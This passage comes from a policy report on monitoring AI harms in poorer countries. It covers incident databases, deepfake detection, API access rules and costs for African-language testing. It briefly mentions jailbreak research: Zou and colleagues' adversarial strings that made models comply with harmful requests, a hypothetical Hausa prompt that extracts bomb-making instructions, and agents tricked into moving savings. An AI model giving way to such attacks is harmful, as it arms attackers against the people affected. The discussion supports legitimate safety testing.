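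Detection software can misjudge voices and faces unlike those it was trained on. It learns small statistical differences between many real and fake examples. If most of the training voices spoke English, it may mistake ordinary features of Yoruba speech for signs of forgery, or miss a fake Yoruba voice. The same can happen with dark skin in poor light if most of the training faces were white and well lit.

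Compression makes it harder to tell whether a video has been manipulated. Messaging apps shrink a video each time somebody uploads it again, discarding fine detail that people hardly notice but that often contains traces of forgery. Compression also leaves marks, such as blocky edges and smeared skin, which a detector can mistake for manipulation. Cheap phones do some of the same damage when they record. Fact-checkers in poorer countries often receive video that was recorded on a cheap phone and compressed repeatedly.

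Even a modest drop in a detector's accuracy matters when most clips are real. Suppose fact-checkers receive 1,000 suspicious clips, of which 50 are fake. A detector that is right 90% of the time about both real and fake clips flags 45 of the fakes and 95 of the real ones, so about a third of the clips it flags are fake. If its accuracy falls to 70% on local recordings, it flags 35 fakes and 285 real clips, so only about one in nine flagged clips is fake. At that error rate, a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording has a good chance of finding a tool that labels it fake.

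Experts do better because they can combine several tools, listen for themselves, and say when they don't know. But their time is scarce, and a rumour that starts the day before an election can spread before they check it. Handling the files also puts the people in them at risk. Each person who handles a fake sexual video exposes the victim to another viewer, and a secretly recorded conversation may identify the person who recorded it. A fact-checker should hesitate before uploading either to a commercial detector.

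Establishing that a recording is fake rarely reveals which model made it. Many programs clone voices, and most are not frontier models. Some developers, including Google, put an invisible watermark in what their models generate. Finding one is strong evidence of origin, but its absence means little because the forger may have used a program that doesn't add one.

### Who holds the logs?

The best evidence of harm from a chatbot would be the log, which records what the user typed, what the model answered, when, and which version was running. The developer, the firm that built the service, or both hold the log. In the hypothetical case of the Kenyan clinics, the nurse has the patient's screenshots but cannot see whether the American model received the Swahili sentence. Juelich had even less evidence, since a commander who had used several chatbots might not remember which one gave which answer.

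Google replied to her study that its experts had found the responses too vague to be useful. If they are right, the testimony about Gemini is weaker than it sounds, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing what the experts saw. Even if Google's judgement is honest, it is unsatisfactory that only the company whose product is in question can examine the evidence.

Asking the same question again does not solve the problem, because companies retire old models and change the filters around them. Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone who kept a copy of a DeepSeek model from 2024 can still ask it a disputed question, although the company's own chatbot may have had filters that the downloaded model lacks.

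Users sometimes have a copy of the conversation. A patient can export her chats and give them to an NGO, and police can seize a suspect's phone. DW quotes an expert who told Britain's parliament that court filings and forensic reports increasingly include chat logs. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that the cell behind a November 2025 bombing in New Delhi had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. That finding links a named product to the attackers, but a chat log alone could not show whether the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

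Companies have good reason not to give conversation logs to anyone who asks. The logs contain people's medical worries, love affairs and political opinions, and a government could pose as a researcher to get them. Under a narrower arrangement, an independent examiner could check one fact, such as whether a particular model gave a particular answer on a certain day, without releasing the conversation.

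The proposal that has received the most attention so far comes from Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, who wants an AI "threat fusion center" to combine what companies, intelligence agencies and researchers know. According to the Washington Examiner, the participants sharing information there would be government officials with security clearance and company representatives. The center would take in interviews like Juelich's, but it is hard to see how an NGO in Maiduguri would get any information from it.

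Governments of rich countries can also sue. DW reported in July 2026 that the Canadian province of British Columbia would sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a mass shooting at a school. A Kenyan clinic with a similar complaint would first have to show that the model was involved, and probably argue for years about whether a Kenyan court could hear the case.

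## Why do incident databases hold so few cases from poorer countries?

The Kenyan clinics could also report their case to an incident database for free and without a lawyer. Few African cases reach these databases. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) compared the two main public ones for February 2020 to July 2026. African cases averaged about 4.2% of the records in the AI Incident Database, where human editors write the entries, and about 1.3% of those in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is mostly automated. Most of the African cases were deepfakes, scams and fraud.

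### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a report, which is a document about an event, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a social media post. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) compared four databases and found that only this one accepted anonymous submissions. The editors also search the news, and Iradukunda notes that they scan African outlets and fact-checking services.

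An editor first looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the new report joins it, so 50 articles about one crash still make one incident. Otherwise the editor works through five questions, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
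3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Did the event harm someone, or come close to it?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

If the answers are all yes, the editor writes a cautious title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The editor does not investigate whether the allegation is true.

The pregnant woman's case easily passes the first four questions but falls short on evidence, because the database records publicly documented allegations and the nurse's screenshots are private. A newspaper, an NGO or the nurse herself would first have to make the story public. The research group's 3,000 test answers would enter only as an "issue", the database's term for a danger that has not yet led to an event. The editors also record near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD would call them hazards, so the two collections differ slightly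 in what they include.

AIAAIC, a British repository of AI incidents and controversies, also takes submissions from anyone, but its rule on sources was stricter when Rodrigues and colleagues examined it. A case needed coverage in trusted mainstream media, and they gave Reuters and the *Financial Times* as examples. A story broadcast only by a county radio station in Kenya would probably not have qualified.

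### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that starts from news gathered by a company called Event Registry. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method used since November 2024. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day are tagged with an AI concept, such as facial recognition. A small OpenAI model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

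The models then classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label. Another model uses three articles to fill in the country, kind of harm and severity, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. The system chooses the three articles by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. New articles can join an event for four days, and later ones will probably appear as a separate event. The 1,000 events produce between 10 and 30 new entries a day; the OECD gives both figures.

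This is much faster than editing by hand. In spring 2026 the OECD counted about 14,650 incidents and hazards in the monitor, while the AI Incident Database had numbered only 1,618 incidents by the end of July. The monitor's African share of 1.3% is therefore roughly 190 entries, and the database's 4.2% is roughly 70. Both figures are approximate because the totals and dates do not match exactly.

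### How big is the gap?

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. If AI harmed people at the same rate everywhere, and each harm were equally likely to be recorded, about 18% of recorded cases would be African.

Africans use AI less than most people, which explains part of the shortfall. Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. About a sixth of the world's working-age people live in Africa. If they used AI at the rate Microsoft estimates for Kenya, 8.7%, they would make up about 8% of the world's users. At Microsoft's average for the "Global South", 16.2%, they would make up about 14%. The true share is probably nearer 8%, because the "Global South" average includes many richer countries in Asia and Latin America.

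| Yardstick | Africa's share | Compared with the OECD monitor's 1.3% | Compared with the AI Incident Database's 4.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 18% | 14 times as high | 4.3 times |
| AI users, at Kenya's rate | 8% | 6 times | 1.9 times |
| AI users, at the "Global South" average | 14% | 11 times | 3.3 times |

At Kenya's rate, lower use would account for about three-fifths of the gap in the OECD monitor and nearly three-quarters of the gap in the AI Incident Database. At the higher rate, it would account for only about a quarter of either gap.

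Usage is a poor denominator for deepfakes and scams, though, and these dominate the African entries. A man in Accra can lose his savings to a fake video of Ghana's president without ever having opened a chatbot, so population is probably a better denominator. The periods also differ, since Iradukunda's shares cover six and a half years and the usage figures only three months. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to turn incident counts into safety rates without a defensible measure of how many people were exposed, which these rough calculations lack.

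Africa's share of cases is three times as large in one collection as in the other. Low AI use cannot explain this difference, because Africans use the same amount of AI whichever collection records the harm. Some of the difference must come from how each collection finds its cases.

The shortage is not limited to Africa. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, of which 424 were from the United States, 59 from Britain and 21 from India. India has about 20 times as many people as Britain, so Britain had nearly 60 times as many recorded cases per person as India.

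### What counts as one entry

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published a report warning that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The OECD's monitor recorded the warning as an entry, *UNDP Warns AI May Widen Global Inequality*, with the label "AI hazard" and more than 30 articles attached. No system had failed, and the entry names no victim, but the label fits the OECD's definition, which covers any "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to harm. One of the articles was classified as background and nearly all the others as hazards, and the entry took the majority label. A count of entries about developing countries would therefore include this forecast, whereas the AI Incident Database normally excludes forecasts.

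Counts can also be far too low, because one entry can cover many incidents. OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) is a single entry about a report in which INTERPOL linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent and put the losses at $484 million. A raw total counts all of those crimes the same as the UNDP's forecast. Boko Haram's use of chatbots over several years is also one entry in the OECD's monitor.

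News about AI contains more discussion of risk than accounts of harm, so any automated collection of that news will too. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset of AI incidents from news reports and had people label a random sample of 2,000 articles about AI. Of these, 193 described a concrete event, 407 only discussed risks, and the rest had nothing to do with risk.

### Why cases go missing

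Both collections include only harms that someone has made public. Iradukunda thinks this explains why deepfakes and scams dominate the African entries. A fake video of a president, for example, is public from the start, and fact-checkers are looking for such videos.

Harm inside an institution is much harder to find. At a round table that Digital Watch summarised in *Toward Collective Action*, the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo cited automated grading systems in African universities that had caused problems for students. A student sees only a mark and may never learn that software chose it. Even when the harm is discovered, it may not fit a database built around events. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.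 They could not say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, or whether the scandal was one incident or thousands.

Incident databases do include such cases, but under the current guide a purely statistical disparity counts only as an "issue", not an incident. An NGO that showed a credit model rejecting informal workers too often would need to identify particular decisions before an editor could record an incident. This makes it harder to record the slow harms that Orembo wants monitors to watch.

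Few reporters in poorer countries specialise in AI. CIPESA's analysis of media coverage in East Africa found that journalists tend to under-report data protection, surveillance and the enforcement of privacy laws. A reporter who does not recognise an AI system may write that a computer error stopped somebody's pension. The article then contains no AI concept for Event Registry to tag, so it never reaches the OECD's models.

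Language matters too, and probably mattered more in the past. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the monitor's method before November 2024 relied on articles in English. That method was in use for almost three-quarters of Iradukunda's period. The OECD is now re-sorting older entries with its new method, but this can hardly recover stories that the old one never collected. More recent entries also draw on other languages, and the one about the UNDP includes articles in Spanish and Portuguese.

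RiskNet gives some idea of how much one extra language can add. Zhang and colleagues extracted about 80,000 reports of specific AI incidents from an archive of 674 million English-language articles, and another 177,000 from a commercial collection of Chinese news. The comparison favors the Chinese collection, because the seller had already selected negative stories about AI, and several reports can describe one incident. Even so, the dataset would lack most of its events if the researchers had searched only in English. A search in Hausa or Amharic would have far less online news to draw on, and the models that sort it might well make more mistakes.

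Incident databases also depend heavily on the work of a few editors. Agarwal and Nene report that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents by May 2024. The database's most common sources were American and British outlets, led by *The Guardian*.

A country's count can rise when an editor looks for cases there, as happened with Kosovo. Reports of fake videos around an election led the editor Daniel Atherton to search Kosovo's local news for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is roughly a fifth of what all of Africa had contributed in more than six years. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research.

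Iradukunda attributes Africa's low share to weak monitoring on the continent and writes that it "is not a failure of the databases." The post appeared on the AI Incident Database's own blog, and Iradukunda thanks two of the database's editors for their comments. Weak monitoring surely matters, but the local press had covered the Kosovo cases before anyone searched for them. A thorough search of Nigerian or Tanzanian newspapers might raise Africa's share faster than any new reporting form. Elections produce an unusual number of fakes, though, so a search in another country might find fewer cases. The database would also need staff to do the work. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes eight years of curating by hand on a tight budget.

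Fear may keep some people from reporting incidents, but the databases can't show how many, because people who stay silent leave no record there. There are real reasons to be afraid. CIVICUS Lens' *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) is an interview about the kind of surveillance that makes people careful. Someone who complains about a city's cameras may be complaining to the authority that uses them to watch people. Anonymous submission helps only a little if the database's editors need a published source, because someone still has to take the risk of publishing.

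These gaps carry over into other organizations' statistics. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, and Our World in Data charts the same data and notes that they probably undercount regions with less media coverage. Three websites that show few African cases may therefore all be using the same records.

### Who would report, check and act?

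Iradukunda proposes the cheapest remedy, which is for African researchers, journalists and NGOs to document cases and submit them to the AI Incident Database. The ILINA Program, where Iradukunda works, is encouraging them to do this. The database's editors would check the sources. Developers and African governments could then act on the information, though nothing would oblige them to.

A regional group could also do some of the checking before a case leaves the country. An editor in the United States cannot easily judge whether the pregnant woman's Swahili idiom is common. ILINA could ask two midwives, remove the patient's name and publish a short account that the editor could cite. The safety hub in Cape Town, which also plans a taxonomy of gender harms, could do the same for the cases in its registers. This work would be slow and would need funding, but it would solve the nurse's problem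 with private evidence.

National schemes could give someone a duty to respond to incident reports. Agarwal and Nene, who work for Indian government institutions, recommend laws for each sector that require or encourage people to report AI incidents, along with regular audits of the databases. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also call for a national incident database. Under a mandatory scheme, the companies and public bodies that run AI systems would submit most reports, and a regulator would verify them and could order changes.

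*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. An older review, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also lists Brazil among the governments that had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting. Mandates can serve purposes other than safety. China's, for example, requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to complain.

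A government may be the wrong body to check complaints about its own software. If a welfare ministry runs the system that stopped a widow's food ration, it has an incentive to find that nothing went wrong. Wei and Heim note that even regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. They also argue that one scheme can seldom both encourage people to admit mistakes and punish them for it. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, the space agency, collect confidential reports. Pilots trust NASA because it does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. In Kenya, a university or a medical association might collect clinics' reports about chatbots on similar terms and leave punishment to the health ministry.

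Their other useful example is pesticide reporting. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories can all report cases, because each knows about a different part of the harm. The same is largely true of AI in a clinic. A scheme that took reports from only one of the nurse, the Nairobi firm and the developer would often get the cause wrong.

Shared reporting formats would make it easier to combine incident records. When Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC in 2024, only six fields matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country, and neither database had one for the language of the conversation, which is the most important fact about the Kenyan case after the harm itself. Without a language field, a researcher looking for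 all cases where a model misunderstood Swahili would have to read the descriptions one by one.

The OECD has developed a common reporting framework and is building an open submission process around it, so that people can report cases the news has missed. In principle, a nurse could then submit her case directly. The OECD does not explain who would verify these submissions, and it currently says it does not independently check the news articles it uses. Submitting a form also gives nobody the power to act, so its value depends on whether a regulator or developer takes the information seriously. A badly designed form could put the patient at risk by asking for identifying details.

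Sharing incidents across borders would bring in institutions with better access to developers. Iradukunda wants African governments and local groups to share incidents through the international network of government AI testing bodies, and through agreements with individual AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. An institute abroad could verify a case by repeating the conversation on the same model, then press the developer to fix the fault. The AI Office could go further, because it enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Venturini and Meira propose an international mechanism that would provide another way to share incidents.

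It is in other countries' own interest to take part, since they use the same models. Armed groups already exchange what they learn. Iradukunda cites the Somali branch of Islamic State, which tested commercial drones and shared the knowledge with other branches.

Some of this information should stay out of public databases. A Hausa prompt that reliably gets bomb-making instructions out of a model would help attackers as much as testers until the developer fixes the weakness. Wei and Heim distinguish between AI safety hazards generally, which people need to hear about in order to avoid, and security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to share. The Kenyan clinic's case should be public so that other clinics can learn from it. To report the Hausa prompt, a small NGO would need a confidential contact at an institute or a developer, and some assurance of a reply.

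## What does it take to test a commercial model from a poorer country?

An NGO usually has to send a model a great many questions to find a dangerous Hausa prompt it can report. In another invented case, a four-person health group in Bahir Dar, in northern Ethiopia, wants to repeat the Swahili pregnancy test in Amharic, again with three commercial models and 3,000 answers for midwives to grade. Typing the questions into a chat window would take more than a week, so the group needs API accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

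### Countries on the list

Companies decide country by country who may open an account. Ethiopians could not officially use Claude until the spring of 2026, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026), and some used it through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. A year earlier, the group could have tested only two of its three models without breaking the rules.

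The table shows which poorer countries were missing from OpenAI's and Google's published lists for their APIs, and from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which covers Claude generally. It includes Venezuela, which the World Bank has not classified in recent years for lack of data.

| Company | Date | Poorer countries missing from the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Kosovo, North Korea, Syria, Venezuela |
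| Google | June 2026 | Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Syria |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Afghanistan, Belarus, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Iran, Kosovo, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Yemen |

American sanctions cannot explain all of this, because all three companies are American and yet they serve different countries. OpenAI serves Afghanistan and Myanmar and Google does not, while Google serves Venezuela and Kosovo and OpenAI does not. Google also suggests that people in countries missing from its list try Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

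Anthropic's list has changed since April. In September 2026 the Congolese government announced that Claude and its API had become available in DR Congo. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, points out that neither Anthropic nor the ministry explained why the country had been missing or what had changed. CENSWEB, a Congolese organisation, had campaigned for access, and the ministry had approached the company, but outsiders can't tell whether either effort made a difference. Mbaya complains that there are no published criteria for a country to meet. An NGO in Mali can see that its country is missing, but it can't challenge the grounds for the exclusion because it doesn't know them.

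It is unclear which countries are missing from Anthropic's list now. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November lists and found them identical, which seems inconsistent with an opening in September. Perhaps Anthropic had listed DR Congo by May and only later let people in. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, names ten countries besides Russia that were still missing in November, including Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. None is in Africa, but Sputnik may not have named every missing country.

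Moving abroad does not always help, because Anthropic also excludes organisations registered in an unsupported country and their staff, wherever the staff are. A health group that has fled Myanmar for Thailand but is still registered in Myanmar therefore cannot use Claude, even though Thailand is a supported country. The exclusion also covers companies in which people from unsupported countries hold a controlling stake. Meduza reported in October that some users said they had lost their accounts after an identity check showed a Russian passport.

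OpenAI may also suspend an account in a supported country for "offering access" to its services in a country that is not on its list, so a Jordanian NGO that lets colleagues in Syria log in could lose its account. It would probably be safer for the Syrians to write the questions, the Jordanians to submit them, and the Syrians to grade the answers.

### Paying in dollars

The group in Bahir Dar next needs a card that works abroad. Many Ethiopian bank cards don't, because the country has long been short of foreign currency and banks ration it. In Nigeria, several large banks suspended international use of their naira cards at the end of 2022 and restored it only in 2025.

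Borrowing a card from a cousin in Washington could work for a while, but the group's donors will want an invoice in the group's name, and the tests will stop if the cousin changes her mind. A card from an unsupported country can reveal where the user is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI will block anyone who pays with a method from a place not on its supported list. When a card fails, Anthropic tells customers to check that its billing address and country of origin are in supported locations.

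A fall in the local currency can sharply reduce what a small budget buys. When Ethiopia let the birr float in July 2024, the price of a dollar rose from about 57 birr to more than 100 within weeks. A grant of 57,000 birr, which had been worth about $1,000, would then have bought less than $570 of API use. A group with that grant could have avoided the loss by buying credits on the day the money arrived, if it had been able to get dollars.

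Larger organisations can buy access through a cloud company or a local reseller instead. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres and networks across Africa, became an authorised reseller of Claude through Amazon's cloud. A local seller could in principle invoice in shillings or rand and accept a bank transfer, but Cassava's announcement does not mention prices or currencies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. Cloud accounts often send the bill after the month has ended, so a programming mistake that repeats the same question all night could use up a four-person group's rent money.

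### Free credits

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, and is "especially interested" in applicants with little money. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be in a supported country and belong to a university or other research organisation, or to a nonprofit that does research. The group in Bahir Dar probably qualifies if it presents its project as a study, but a freelance reporter following up a nurse's complaint probably does not.

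OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants should expect their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. If the group applies in early January, it can start in late April or May. By then, the clinic may be using a different model from the one that alarmed the nurse.

The credits don't remove the need for a card. A free account can send only a limited number of requests at a time, and OpenAI will consider raising the limit only after the account holder registers a valid payment card, on which it places a temporary $5 hold. For a group whose bank cards do not work abroad, the card requirement could be a bigger obstacle than the $1,000.

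OpenAI lists misuse, fairness and effects on society among the topics it wants to support, so the programme pays for scrutiny of OpenAI's own products. The credits work only on publicly available models, and they cover only one of the group's three models.

Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program for research on AI safety and alignment. It offers larger credits to scientists, up to $20,000 according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), but that program is meant to speed up science with Claude, and a test of Claude's Amharic would not fit it well. In Rwanda, Anthropic has promised API credits to the government's software developers. The credits will help ministries build services on Claude, but the agreement gives nothing to an NGO in Kigali that wants to check those services.

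Google has long offered a free tier for some of its models, with low usage limits. It is good enough for a pilot with invented questions. The group should not enter a patient's words there, because Google's terms have allowed the company to use what people enter to improve its products. For the same reason, the test questions could end up in a later model's training data.

### What a language costs

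A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The developer built this vocabulary from a large body of text, giving common strings of characters their own entries, so common English words are usually one token each. Amharic was rare in that text, so the tokenizer breaks its words into many small tokens, and the company charges for each one. Some of these tokens are smaller than a single letter, because computers store each letter of the Ethiopic script as three bytes.

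*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured how many more tokens 20 African languages need than English. It counted the tokens that 11 tokenizers produced for human translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and text in N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, needed 8.92 times as many. The ranking and ratios were almost exactly the same for a second collection of texts.

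The table shows what $1,000 in credits buys in each language. It assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, for both questions and answers, and a short exchange that takes 300 tokens in English. Actual prices vary by model, and companies usually charge more for answers than for questions, but the ratios between the languages would stay the same.

| Language | Tokens per exchange | Exchanges for $1,000 | Cost of 3,000 exchanges |
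| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 300 | 333,000 | $9 |
| Median African language | 564 | 177,000 | $17 |
| Amharic | 2,220 | 45,000 | $67 |
| N'Ko | 2,676 | 37,000 | $80 |

The Amharic test therefore costs more than seven times as much as the same test in English, but it is still cheap. Many newer models also write long reasoning that the user pays for but does not see. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning in English before each answer, the 3,000 exchanges cost about $217 in Amharic and $159 in English. Both totals are higher, but the Amharic test now costs only about 36% more than the English one, because most of the tokens are in English in both cases.

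Paying the midwives costs more than using the API. If each answer takes two minutes to grade and two midwives read every answer, grading takes 200 hours in total, or $800 at an assumed $4 an hour. Even counting hidden reasoning tokens, the model would have to cost about $37 per million tokens for the API bill to match that. Another model could do the grading for a few dollars, but if it also misinterprets the phrase to mean that a bottle has broken, it will mark wrong answers as correct.

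Prices are also falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, an Amharic test would cost in nine months what the English one costs now. The midwives' wages are already the main expense for short questions and answers, and they will probably become a larger share of the total because they will not fall like that.

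Epoch's estimate is for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, but a monitor has to test the model that people use, and the newest models are often expensive. A cheaper model that matches last year's score on an English science test may also be worse at Amharic. Some tests are also much longer than a question and an answer. A group testing whether a model acting as an agent can be tricked into sending away a farmer's savings might have to let it work through hundreds of steps in each run.

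Cheaper tokens don't fix every part of the penalty, either. A model can take in only a certain number of tokens at once, so a text in N'Ko can be only about 11% as long as one in English. A group that wants to test whether a model can summarise a long Amharic court judgment may find that the judgment doesn't fit. The model also takes longer to write its answer, in proportion to the number of tokens. Better tokenizers reduce the penalty, but none that *The African Language Tax* tested removes it. The best, from Google's Gemma 4, has an average penalty of 2.38, compared with 3.31 for one of OpenAI's older tokenizers.

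### Testers who lose their accounts

To learn whether safeguards work in Amharic, a tester has to ask the model in Amharic for things it should refuse. To the company, this looks like misuse. An election monitor who asks for 500 false messages about polling stations is breaking Anthropic's rules, even if she deletes every one. Meduza reports that in November 2026 Anthropic clarified its ban on deceiving voters. Anthropic also banned "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models. The word "needless" presumably means that a tester may still insult a model to see how it responds.

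OpenAI says it supports responsible safety research, but researchers must follow the same usage policies as everyone else, even if they received its credits. If OpenAI suspends an account over a test, the researcher can appeal to OpenAI. The group in Bahir Dar might lose its credits and stored results while it waits for a reply, so it should save every answer on its own computer as it goes.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies worry that anyone who wanted to misuse a model would claim to be a researcher, so Longpre's team suggested that independent institutions such as universities could vouch for applicants.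 More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The second promise matters more to a small NGO, because a company in California is unlikely to sue it but can easily suspend its account, even automatically. But an Ethiopian group without a partner university might not find anyone the company would trust to vouch for it. An African research network could vouch for such groups if developers agreed to accept its judgement.

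These protections are still mostly voluntary. In October 2024 American officials declined to exempt AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because they thought the testers' difficulties came from the platforms' own control over access rather than from that law. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws for its clients, published a standard promise for AI developers to adopt. A developer's promise does not bind the police or prosecutors, so if a test produces extremist propaganda in Hausa, a Nigerian prosecutor may still investigate the files.

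### What an API hides

Suppose the group does all this and finds that one model misreads an Amharic idiom 9 times out of 20. It knows that the model fails but not why, and its options depend on how much access it has. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager of Oxford sorted the kinds of access that researchers need. The most basic is sampling, which means sending questions and reading the answers. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, requires deeper access, and inspecting and changing the model's internal workings requires deeper access still. Researchers also need information about the model, such as which version they are using and how the developer trained it.

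An ordinary API account mainly lets the group send prompts and read the replies. Some companies also show the probabilities the model assigned to different words, which could reveal that it nearly got the idiom right. With fine-tuning, the group could check whether 200 examples of Amharic idioms fix the problem. With access to the model's internals, it could look for signs that the model had recognised the idiom but still produced the wrong advice. If the developer disclosed the training data, the group could check whether the expression was in it.

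Sampling a model through its API can mislead, because the company adds instructions and filters to its chatbot and may give free users a smaller model. To describe what a student in Addis Ababa gets on her phone, the group also has to test the app, slowly and by hand.

The API is still enough for a lot of monitoring. A group can use it to measure how often a model fails, in which languages and on what kinds of questions, which is usually what a health ministry wants to know. A group with no one trained to interpret a model's internals would gain little from access to them.

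### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles. A group doesn't need an account that a company could refuse because of its country or payment card, or later suspend. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, examine the model's internals, retrain it and store patients' words on its own machine. A Syrian group that none of the three American companies will serve may still be able to download a Chinese model.

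A group that runs an open-weight model itself needs enough memory to hold it. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. The strongest open-weight models are much bigger. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight specialised chips with 80 gigabytes apiece can hold. Downloading the model over a connection of 10 megabits a second takes more than six days. The group could rent the chips from a cloud company, but it would again need a foreign payment card.

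Compression can also distort test results. Kelly Marchisio and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, found in 2024 that it harms performance most in languages with non-Latin scripts. If a compressed model gives bad advice in Amharic, the compression may be the cause, and a clinic that runs the full version might never see the fault.

Results from an open-weight model may not apply to a closed one, because the two have different training data and safeguards. The evidence on whether attacks carry over is mixed. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked about 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are no longer in use, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that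 a weakness in one model will appear in another. Ireri and colleagues may still be right that similar training produces similar faults. A group can also use an open-weight model to develop its questions cheaply, then spend its credits on checking the most worrying results against the closed models.

Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake. A small firm in Nairobi may well run one to save money, and the tester can then use exactly the same parameters as the firm.

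### Lessons from the campaign for platform data

Testing a model doesn't show what its users ask it or what it tells them. African researchers have met the same problem with social media, and have campaigned for platforms to give them the data that researchers elsewhere can get. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give data to vetted researchers, but only to study risks in the EU, so a researcher in Accra cannot rely on it to find out how a rumour spread in Ghana.

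Without such a law, a company can withdraw access whenever it likes. In August 2024, four months before Ghana's presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists and fact-checkers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. Newsrooms had a harder time getting access to the replacement Meta offered. AI companies can likewise withdraw researcher credits and free tiers for their models.

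The campaign's demands would need some changes for chatbots, because conversations with them are private, unlike many social media posts. Developers could instead publish how many people use the model in each country and language, what they broadly use it for, and how often it refuses. The group in Bahir Dar could then at least find out whether many women ask about pregnancy in Amharic before it pays two midwives to read 3,000 answers.

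## What happens to outside scrutiny when the strongest models are restricted?

The health group in Bahir Dar can at least buy access to the models that companies sell to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not sell to the group or to almost anyone else. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* reports that internal tests had suggested the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

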